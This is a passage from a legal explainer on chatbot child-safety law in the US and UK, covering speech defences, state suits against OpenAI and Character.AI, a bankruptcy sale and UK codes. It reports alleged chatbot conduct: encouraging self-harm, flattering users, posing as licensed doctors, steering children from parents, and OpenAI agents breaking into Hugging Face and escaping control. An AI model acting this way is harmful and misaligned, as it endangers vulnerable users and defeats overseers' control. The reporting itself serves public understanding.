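Criminal cases about messages between people suggest a similar limit. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself, and rejected her First Amendment defence. Minnesota's highest court was more protective of speech in 2014, when it struck down a ban on encouraging suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it. A chatbot's message should not receive more protection than the same message from a person, so a family could accept that the output is speech and still have a case if the facts were extreme.

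Most plaintiffs prefer to avoid the question by challenging a product's design instead of its message. This has worked against social media companies. In March 2026 a Minnesota judge rejected TikTok's First Amendment defence because the state objected to how the app's features worked, not to specific content (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). The same approach suits claims about a chatbot's age checks much better than claims about its sycophancy, which a plaintiff cannot prove without pointing to what the model wrote.

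A pending Florida case tests how far this approach extends. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. OpenAI, which denies it had a duty to warn, asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss her suit, Law360 reported. In October she responded that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its *conduct*, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December, the court did not appear to have ruled on the motion.

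OpenAI has said that ChatGPT gave factual information that was widely available elsewhere and did not encourage harm. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on similar grounds, noting that someone who fears school shootings might well ask what would happen after one. If the widow's case depends on individual answers like these, the First Amendment is a serious obstacle, since courts are very reluctant to punish anyone for supplying accurate public information. Her case is stronger if she can show that OpenAI should have had a safeguard to recognise the pattern across the user's conversations. A ruling for OpenAI would not necessarily help a companion provider, whose chatbot may have professed love to a child or encouraged a suicide.

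### Why the First Amendment may be the stronger defence

Section 230 does not protect a company for words it wrote itself, whereas the First Amendment protects a company's own speech and its users' right to receive it. Congress can amend Section 230, but neither it nor a state legislature can override the First Amendment, which applies to new chatbot statutes as well as to lawsuits.

A company cannot easily use both defences for the same text, because Section 230 covers only content from another provider, while the company's own speech rights cover only its own expression. Crowell & Moring warn in a follow-up article that generated output might qualify for neither. They draw this from a ruling of August 5, 2026, in which Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law on addictive feeds. He described a personalised feed as "a mirror" of the user's interests rather than the platform's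 own speech. The platforms have appealed the ruling. A sycophantic chatbot is arguably a mirror too, although it writes the text itself.

How much the First Amendment protects a provider depends on what a court or legislature demands of it. A law that singles out speech for its content usually has to pass *strict scrutiny*, meaning it must be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. A law that applies regardless of what is said faces an easier test. The table roughly ranks possible demands on a provider, but no court has yet settled how these rules apply to a chatbot's text.

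| Demand | Does it depend on what the chatbot says? | Likely First Amendment obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the conversation after an hour | No | Low to moderate |
| Show a crisis line when a user mentions suicide | Partly, because the company must add a factual message | Low to moderate |
| Refuse sexually explicit conversations with minors | Yes | Low to moderate, because minors have no right to material that is obscene for them |
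| Never express affection to minors | Yes | High |
| Never flatter a user or agree with a harmful belief | Yes | Very high |

The problem is less serious with damages for a missing safeguard than with the orders at the bottom of the table. Negligence law applies to every kind of business, and a verdict leaves the company to decide how to prevent the next injury. A judge who orders a company to change what its model says must specify which statements are acceptable, and the company risks punishment for contempt if the model produces an unacceptable one. The order also affects millions of conversations that harmed nobody. When xAI sued to block a Colorado AI law, the trade group NetChoice made a political version of this objection, saying the state was forcing "ideological conformity" on private companies.

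An order to retrain the model raises a further problem if adults use the same weights. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the government could not protect children from indecent material online by suppressing a large amount of speech that adults had a right to receive. A filter that works only on teenagers' accounts largely avoids this problem, if the company can tell which users are teenagers. The First Amendment may therefore lead courts to prefer safeguards outside the model, such as filters, even where changing the model would protect children better.

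The America First Policy Institute is more confident about regulation, arguing that if a government can restrict a product or service offline, it can restrict the digital counterpart. The Supreme Court did uphold a Texas law in 2025 that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. But *Brown* shows that a state cannot stop a shop from selling a violent video game to a 15-year-old, even though it can stop the shop from selling them beer.

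The closest dispute in an appeals court concerns images. Minnesota prohibits companies from letting users create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argues that the law restricts speech based on its content. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not assess which side was likely to win. On October 2, 2026, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order does not decide whether the law is constitutional.

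Section 230 and the First Amendment give little protection to a company that misled parents about its product. Section 230 does not cover the company's own advertisements, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. A state that sues over a false promise of safety can therefore avoid most of the argument about whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

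## What do state attorneys general want from chatbot companies?

State attorneys general want chatbot companies to pay penalties, stop advertising their products as safe for teenagers when they are not, and add safeguards that a court can enforce. Since June 2026, at least ten states have sued OpenAI over harm to its users. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued Character.AI. None of these cases appears to have reached trial by early December 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, so the states are also trying to influence what happens to its users' private conversations.

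| State | Defendant | Filed in 2026 | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Character.AI | January | The company endangered children and misused their data |
| Pennsylvania | Character.AI | May | Characters posed as doctors |
| Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | June 1 | OpenAI sold a dangerous product as a safe one |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | October 14 | ChatGPT hurt children, and OpenAI misled the public about its safety |
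| Texas | OpenAI and Altman | October 23 | ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children |
| California | OpenAI | November 16 | OpenAI's agents attacked another company (not a case about children) |

### Why the states use consumer protection law

Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. Florida's statute is fairly typical, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out how courts have interpreted it. A practice is *deceptive* if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave them worse off. It is *unfair* if it offends public policy and is unethical, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers.

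To prove deception, a state compares what a company told the public with what its product did, so it avoids the difficulty families have in proving causation.

Florida objects to OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", but a judge could dismiss that as a slogan too vague to be false. The state also quotes OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which is easier to attack because it is much more specific. Investigators could test it by opening accounts as fictitious teenagers, as New Mexico did with Meta.

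A state can use the ban on unfair practices even if the company promised nothing. Under one test that Florida cites, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. On benefits, OpenAI could answer that millions of teenagers use ChatGPT for homework without coming to harm.

### What a violation could cost

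Florida's maximum civil penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful under the statute if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

The state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. The table applies the maximum to the lowest numbers that fit those descriptions. The number of advertisements is invented.

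| What the court counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each Florida user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each Florida user | 2,000,000 | $20 billion |

The largest figure is 40,000 times the smallest, although the statute and the company's conduct are the same in every row. A judge can impose much less than the maximum, and the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In Kentucky, where the usual limit is $2,000, the maximum for the same 20,000 children would be $40 million.

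The Florida Attorney General may find the middle row easiest to defend, because the law separately protects each child under 13 whose data OpenAI collected without a parent's consent. It is harder to argue that OpenAI violated the law once for each of the two million people who used a product it had advertised too generously, since many of them never saw the advertisements.

### Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI

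Kentucky's suit makes consumer protection claims about the danger to children and what the company told the public about it. It also makes privacy claims about the company's collection of children's data and its use of that data to train its models. The state wants penalties and a court order requiring the company to change its practices.

The privacy claims could affect the model as well as the app around it, but Kentucky's general privacy statute took effect only in January 2026. By then, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Kentucky will probably need to rely on its older consumer protection statute for most of what happened before that change.

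The change is also Character.AI's best argument against an injunction. The company called its measures "more conservative than our peers". But they do not excuse earlier conduct, and because they are voluntary, the company could reverse them at any time unless a court ordered it to keep them.

The case mattered well beyond Kentucky because of the company's size. In a later court filing, other states used Kentucky's complaint as their source for the company's own count of more than 21.6 million American accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

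Pennsylvania's suit is narrower and concerns characters that allegedly presented themselves as doctors. Megan Garcia similarly alleged that her son had talked to a character claiming to be a licensed therapist. A state can support such a claim with a transcript and its own register of licensed professionals, and does not need to show that anybody followed the character's advice.

Character.AI could reply that it tells users its characters are fictional. This is a good defence for a wizard or a pirate, but a weaker one for a character that assures a distressed user it holds a medical licence, because the user has a practical reason to want that to be true. Filtering out claims to hold a licence would also be a narrow remedy, since a character could still give the same bad advice in the role of a friend.

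### Florida v. OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General filed the state's suit in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. It has ten claims:

- four under the consumer protection statute, for practices that were unfair, unconscionable or deceptive, or that broke federal rules on children's data
- negligence and gross negligence
- strict liability for a defective design and for a failure to warn
- fraudulent misrepresentation
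- public nuisance

Florida expressly avoids suing OpenAI under federal law, probably because a federal claim would let OpenAI move the case to federal court. It cites the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act only as evidence that OpenAI's handling of data from children under 13 was unfair under Florida law.

Beyond its claims about advertising, Florida alleges that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human characteristics when it uses first-person pronouns and emotional language. If a court agreed, a companion chatbot's whole way of talking could be a deceptive practice. This is probably the most ambitious of the consumer protection arguments, and one of the weakest for adults, most of whom know they are talking to software. It is more plausible for a ten-year-old. OpenAI would also have a stronger First Amendment defence here than against the advertising claims, because this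 argument targets the chatbot's own words.

In its negligence claims, Florida argues that OpenAI took on a duty to make ChatGPT reasonably safe when it chose to offer it in the state, and that this duty was "heightened" because the danger was so great. The state asks for a judgment that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers. A ruling in Florida's favour could help families who sue later.

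But the state gives up some of its advantage by pleading negligence, defective design and fraud, because it then has to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused actual damage. A judge could dismiss those claims and still let the consumer protection claims go to trial.

Florida's design claims vary in strength. The state argues that ordinary consumers do not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, which fits the consumer-expectations test well. It also argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, citing OpenAI's acknowledgment that AI could cause human extinction. That acknowledgment does little to show that this product was defective when a teenager used it. OpenAI's admission that a 2025 update to GPT-4o had made its replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" is more useful evidence.

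Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. It alleges that he chose the product's features and pushed GPT-4o's release without enough safety review. The state would have to show that he took part in the conduct himself, because a chief executive is not automatically liable for everything a company does.

The orders that Florida seeks are less dramatic than its allegations. OpenAI would have to:

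- tell parents what data it collects from children under 13, and get their verifiable consent first
- let parents review that data and refuse further use of it
- collect no more from a child than the service needs, and keep it secure
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and start warning about them
- stop the unfair and deceptive practices described in the complaint

The last of these could apply very broadly, because the listed practices include offering features that promote compulsive use and releasing a product without adequate safety testing. A judge would have to turn it into specific instructions before OpenAI could know whether it was complying. Florida wants damages, including punitive damages, on top of the penalties.

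Prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation into the company before the state filed its civil suit, according to a press release from the Florida Attorney General. They did so after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

### The October suits

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

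The Arizona allegation is especially relevant to companion chatbots. A reply that steers a child away from her parents distances her from the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. It also undermines parental controls as a defence.

*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa also accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors. Iowa's petition relies partly on lawsuits by parents, including a case in which ChatGPT allegedly told a teenager that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. The parents' allegations are still unproved, and Iowa will need its own evidence.

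The attorneys general had several reasons to sue separately. Brenna Bird of Iowa said that each could use their own state's consumer fraud statute. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted a Nebraska jury to assess the harm done there. Kris Kobach of Kansas argued that it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, which had not held even a committee vote on most of the more than 150 bills before it.

Separate suits also put more pressure on OpenAI. The federal courts combined the social media cases before one judge, but no procedure can do that for cases in the courts of different states. OpenAI may have to defend its conduct before eight judges and answer eight sets of document demands. A loss in one state could expose internal records that the other seven would then use. This gives OpenAI a good reason to seek a single settlement, as Meta did.

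OpenAI told Levy that it already builds protections for children into ChatGPT. It said that teenage users spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it, and that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.

Those figures are reasonable evidence against the suggestion that ChatGPT addicts teenagers in general, but they show little about the heaviest users. If 95 teenagers used it for five minutes a day and five used it for three hours, the average would be just under 14 minutes. A teenager who does homework with ChatGPT in the afternoon and confides in it at night would still count among the nine in ten.

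OpenAI also said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Industry-wide policies are sensible, but wanting them is no defence to a claim that OpenAI's own statements were false.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman nine days later. The suit alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state also accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT's safety deceptively, according to Kite (2026) in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

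### Letters, investigations and the federal regulator

Before most of these suits, the attorneys general set out their demands in letters. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies after Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots' conversations with children. In the letter, published by their national association, NAAG (2025), they urged the companies to see their products "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator". They gave little guidance beyond telling the companies to err on the side of child safety.

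A few weeks later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers. They had unusual leverage because both can regulate nonprofits such as OpenAI's parent organisation and were reviewing its restructuring plans, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent 13 companies a much more specific letter about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and a procedure for notifying users who had received a psychologically harmful reply. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia led the group, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*.

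The December letter went further than Florida's lawsuit by asking companies to deal with flattery itself. The letter is not legally binding. Its main legal value may be as evidence to help a state prove that a violation was wilful, since a company that received it can hardly claim later that it did not know sycophancy might hurt people.

Forty-two states have joined an investigation of OpenAI. Attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue. States began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's suit in 2024 and concluded that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

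The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025, it opened its first inquiry into companion chatbots by ordering Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions. It asked how they test for harm to children, limit children's use, inform parents and make money from the time people spend talking to the chatbots.

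The FTC used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting wrongdoing. Such a study can lead to enforcement, but the FTC ordinarily cannot obtain civil penalties for a company's first violation of its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can seek them for violations of the rules on data from children under 13. States can seek penalties for a first violation, which is one reason their suits matter so much.

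Some state demands now concern OpenAI's research rather than its service for teenagers. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Iowa Attorney General, fifteen attorneys general then demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely. Florida's lawsuit, filed before the attack, does not seek such control over research.

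California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept strict control over its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up related profits. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

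California's case, like the child-safety suits, alleges a false safety promise and a public nuisance. If a court rules that a misleading statement about internal testing violates consumer protection law, a state could use the ruling against a company that exaggerates how carefully it tests its companion chatbot with teenagers.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business under court supervision. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and also cited high development costs.

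Lawsuits may therefore not have been the only cause of the company's collapse. *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Disney had also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees before the bankruptcy.

Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's technology, excluding the app and any user data. The court approved Disney as the *stalking horse*, a first bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. Stenlund reports that the judge let the process continue over the states' objection that it favoured Disney.

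Forty attorneys general filed a notice on October 14 about any sale of Character.AI. The Illinois Attorney General explained that the company held users' private conversations about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The states also worried that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors' access, because no law or order had compelled Character.AI to adopt them. They did not yet oppose a particular sale but reserved the right to do so.

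The attorneys general, whose number had grown to 42, did object in November. They told the court that the sale would cover more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The company had told users in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information".

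That promise has legal force in a bankruptcy. If a company's policy forbids the transfer of personal information, the court generally has to consider the privacy consequences before approving a sale that breaks the policy, though it can still approve the sale with conditions.

The identity of the bidder made the states more suspicious. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on November 13, and the next day Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the app. *42 States Move to Block Character.AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company first offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. An investment fund owns it, according to the later report *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). A new company has no record of protecting children that the states could examine, although forming one for an acquisition is common and not sinister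 in itself.

Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million and that Disney had won a licence for $20 million. About $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, so neither was final in early December.

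The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This is a real concession to the states, but it depends on Character.AI knowing which users are children. The buyer would still receive the conversations of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult and whom the company never identified as a minor. The exclusion also doesn't protect an adult who confided in a character posing as a therapist.

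### What the bankruptcy means for claimants

A bankruptcy automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company. A family with a claim normally has to submit it to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Governments enforcing public safety and consumer protection laws are exempt from the pause, so Kentucky and Pennsylvania can probably continue their cases and obtain injunctions. But they cannot collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy.

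The two winning bids include about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's reported debts even before counting lawyers' fees. Lenders with rights over particular assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain debts such as unpaid wages. Families generally share what remains with other ordinary creditors. In a liquidation, penalties that don't compensate anyone are paid after those creditors.

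To use invented numbers, suppose a company had $30 million left for ordinary creditors with valid claims worth $120 million. Each would receive 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $6 million claim would get $1.5 million. The enormous penalties the states calculate are irrelevant to a company that can't pay its creditors in full.

The company is also selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In general, a family whose child was hurt before the sale can claim against the sale money but not against the new owner. After the sale, the new owner has to obey the law and can be sued by a child injured from then on. But the new owner is not bound by Character.AI's voluntary safety promises unless the contract or the court imposes them, so the states want safeguards written into the sale.

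Families may have better prospects against defendants that are not bankrupt. The automatic pause on lawsuits ordinarily protects only the bankrupt company, and Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot cancel claims against such third parties without the claimants' consent. Insurance may also cover some claims.

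The states want to keep children's conversations away from buyers in the sale. Deleting the conversations would protect privacy most completely, but it would also destroy evidence that families may need to prove what a chatbot told their child. The court could protect both privacy and evidence by ordering an independent party to keep a sealed copy until the claims are resolved.

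## What does UK law require of chatbots that children use?

The UK rules that matter most are data protection law and the Online Safety Act 2023. Data protection law, enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires a company whose chatbot handles children's information to assess the risks to them before launch and design the service with their interests in mind. The Online Safety Act, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, requires some online services to protect all users from illegal content and children from other harmful content. The Act left out many chatbots that only hold one-to-one conversations. In spring 2026 Parliament gave ministers two powers that could help close this gap, but by early December they had not made regulations on chatbots under either.

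### How the Children's Code takes effect

The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner to write a code of practice on age-appropriate design. The resulting *Age appropriate design code*, usually called the Children's Code, contains 15 standards. It came into force in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt. The UK culture department's *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (DCMS, 2020) lists apps, connected toys, search engines, social media and online games among the services the code covers.

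The Code explains how the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, applies to children. The Commissioner wrote in the foreword that it "is not a new law", and a company does not break the law merely by departing from one of its standards. But the courts and the regulator must take the Code into account where relevant, and the summary of the ICO's *Age appropriate design* warns that companies that ignore it will probably struggle to demonstrate compliance. An industry safety standard has a similar effect in an American negligence case, where a company that ignores the standard is not automatically careless but needs a good explanation.

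The Code applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. Mondaq's *Children's personal data and the Children's Code* notes that this includes services children use even though the company did not design them for children. Banning minors in the terms of use is therefore not enough, and a provider has to keep children out in practice or follow the Code. Few providers of general assistants could argue that children are unlikely to use them, since eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

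### A teenager's secrets in a chatbot's memory

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she has stopped eating lunch and that her parents don't know. The software saves a note of this and adds it to later conversations. At least seven of the Code's standards affect what the provider can do with that note.

Two of them apply before the feature exists. The provider must carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, which describes what it will do with the data, why this is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong, and how it will reduce the risks. For a memory feature, the assessment should consider who could read the notes and how the chatbot might, three weeks later, use something a child confided about food. If a high risk would remain, the provider must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data. It must also treat the *best interests of the child* as a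 primary consideration. The provider can still make money, but it would struggle to justify a feature that earns more by making a lonely teenager more dependent.

Under the standard on *data minimisation*, the provider may keep only what it needs for the part of the service that the child is actively and knowingly using. If she mentioned lunch in passing while asking for help with algebra, the provider has no obvious reason to keep the note, but it has a better argument if she chose a companion because it remembers her life. *Default settings* must give a high level of privacy unless there is a compelling reason for a different setting, so memory should normally be off until she turns it on. Information about her health also needs an extra legal justification, such as her explicit consent.

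Other standards limit how the provider uses the note. *Profiling* means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her mood. Profiling should also be off by default unless the provider has a compelling reason, and the provider must protect her from its harmful effects. The standard on *detrimental use of data* rules out uses that evidence has shown to harm children's wellbeing or that go against official advice. A provider would find it very hard to defend software that used the note to send her an affectionate message every lunchtime and draw her back to the app.

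The standard on *nudge techniques* covers only designs that push children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings. A clear example would be a character that coaxed the girl into turning on its memory by telling her how much it hated forgetting her. If the character begged her not to log off, the ICO would probably have to rely on the standard on detrimental use instead.

These standards can conflict with safety. A chatbot that forgot earlier conversations could miss the danger in messages like Sewell's last ones. The Code allows exceptions for a compelling reason based on the child's interests. A provider might keep a short-lived record of warning signs that only its crisis-detection software can use, separate from the persona's memory and any training data. It would have to explain that choice in its impact assessment.

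### The investigation of Snap's My AI

The ICO has already examined a chatbot's impact assessments. Snap launched My AI for paying Snapchat subscribers on February 27, 2023, and for everyone else on April 19. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, could answer questions, recommend restaurants and join group chats. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK at the time, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

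The ICO opened an investigation into Snap's chatbot in June 2023 and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on October 6. It provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before launch, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snap had produced four versions of its assessment, but according to Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, these contained only a brief analysis of the risks, in a table.

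Snap then wrote a fifth version of the assessment. According to Bird & Bird's *Snap My AI*, this version looked more closely at the risks to teenagers, considered how generative AI differed from Snap's earlier technology, and explained how well each safeguard would work. In the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner*, dated May 21, 2024, the Commissioner concluded that the assessment had complied with the law as of November 22, 2023.

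The Commissioner also dropped the allegation that Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch. Snap had written in its early assessments that My AI posed a high risk to children that the company had not reduced. Such a risk would have made consultation compulsory, but Snap persuaded the Commissioner that the statement was a mistake and that it had never held that view. It is still concerning that a company could make such a mistake about children and repeat it in documents meant to identify risks.

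My AI was available to every Snapchat user for about seven months before Snap had an adequate assessment, and the ICO took no enforcement action. Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO’s Snap decision on genAI enforcement* describes this as a sign that the regulator wanted to support innovation, at least for now. An ICO director called the case "a warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024). Still, a company could reasonably have concluded that it risked little by launching first and assessing later.

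The Commissioner found that Snap had properly considered the risks of My AI, but did not find that the chatbot was safe for a 13-year-old or test it against the rest of data protection law. Snap was accountable for the chatbot even though OpenAI supplied the underlying technology. A small provider that uses another company's model has the same duty to assess what it offers to children.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

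The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put some of the Code's ideas into the UK GDPR. Since February 5, 2026, online services that children are likely to use have had to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they design how they handle data, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. These matters include how best to protect and support children who use the service, and the fact that children may be less aware of the risks and have different needs at different ages. A company that ignores them now breaches the law directly, whatever the status of the Code. A revised Code does not appear to have taken effect by early December 2026.

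The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* also lets ministers raise the age at which a child can consent to an online service's use of their personal data from 13 to as much as 16, for all services or only for some. This might have less effect than it seems, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data. A provider could argue that it needs to use a 14-year-old's messages to supply the service she asked for.

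### Which chatbots did the Online Safety Act cover?

The Online Safety Act calls its main obligations "duties of care", but they differ from the duty in American negligence law. Companies owe them under the statute, Ofcom enforces them, and the Act does not expressly let an injured child sue for a breach.

Services covered by the Online Safety Act have had to reduce the risk of illegal content since March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Woodhouse, 2026). Services that children are likely to use must also keep them away from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, among other things.

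Parliament wrote these duties for social networks and search engines. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains how they apply to chatbots. It refers to Sewell's death without naming him. Other users had created chatbots that imitated two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, according to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*.

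| Type of chatbot | Does the 2023 Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Characters that users create and share with other users | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| A chatbot in a group chat, or one whose replies users can share on the service | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| An assistant that searches the web | Yes, as a search service |
| A chatbot that generates pornographic images | Yes, and the provider must check users' ages |
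| A companion that talks to one person, with no web search or sharing | No |

The first two rows are based on the accounts of Ofcom's letter in Gordons' *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024) and DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act chatbots and Gen AI*. The law firm RPC lists the same three types of service in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) and notes that many standalone chatbots fall outside all of them.

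The UK's Online Safety Act covers services like Character.AI because their users write and share characters. A company that writes all its own characters and keeps every conversation private has fewer duties under the Act, even though it has more control over what a child reads. In the United States, by contrast, a company might claim protection under Section 230 because a user wrote the character.

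Some of the duties may not apply even to a chatbot within the Act. An assistant that can search the web counts as a search service, but the duties on search services concern search results, so they probably do not cover a reply about suicide that the model writes without searching. The age-check rules for companies that publish their own pornography exclude text-only material, so they do not cover written erotic role-play.

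In 2026, Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok. Because of the gap in the law, it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), even though both used the same chatbot.

### How ministers plan to close the gap

In February 2026 the government promised to close the loophole, PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* reported. The House of Lords went further on March 18, voting to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend Ofcom's powers, and two Acts that became law at the end of April follow that approach.

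The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit serious crimes. They can require AI services to assess and reduce these risks, and can give Ofcom power to investigate and fine those services. The power to amend would cover a chatbot that generates child abuse images, and is also meant to cover one that encourages suicide. The second case is legally awkward because, as in California, the crime of encouraging suicide depends on a person's intention. Ministers can rewrite the Act's provisions on bots, and may need to do so to cover this case.

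The power does not cover content that is harmful but legal. A social network must keep posts that promote eating disorders away from children, but ministers could not use this power to impose the same duty on a one-to-one chatbot that praised the 15-year-old for skipping lunch, unless its replies were illegal. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* suggests that the other Act may help.

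Under the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, ministers can require companies to block children's use of particular internet services or features, or to restrict it, for example by limiting the hours, even if the content is legal. Ministers could therefore bar younger teenagers from romantic personas or long-term memory. It would be harder to use this power against sycophancy, which a company cannot simply switch off for one age group.

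Ministers have announced three measures for chatbots so far. Two are in DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the technology department's response to a consultation that drew more than 116,000 replies:

- Under-18s will not be able to use chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content.
- Other chatbots will not be able to offer children features that enable sexually explicit conversations or sexual role-play.
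- Chatbots will have to impose breaks on users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

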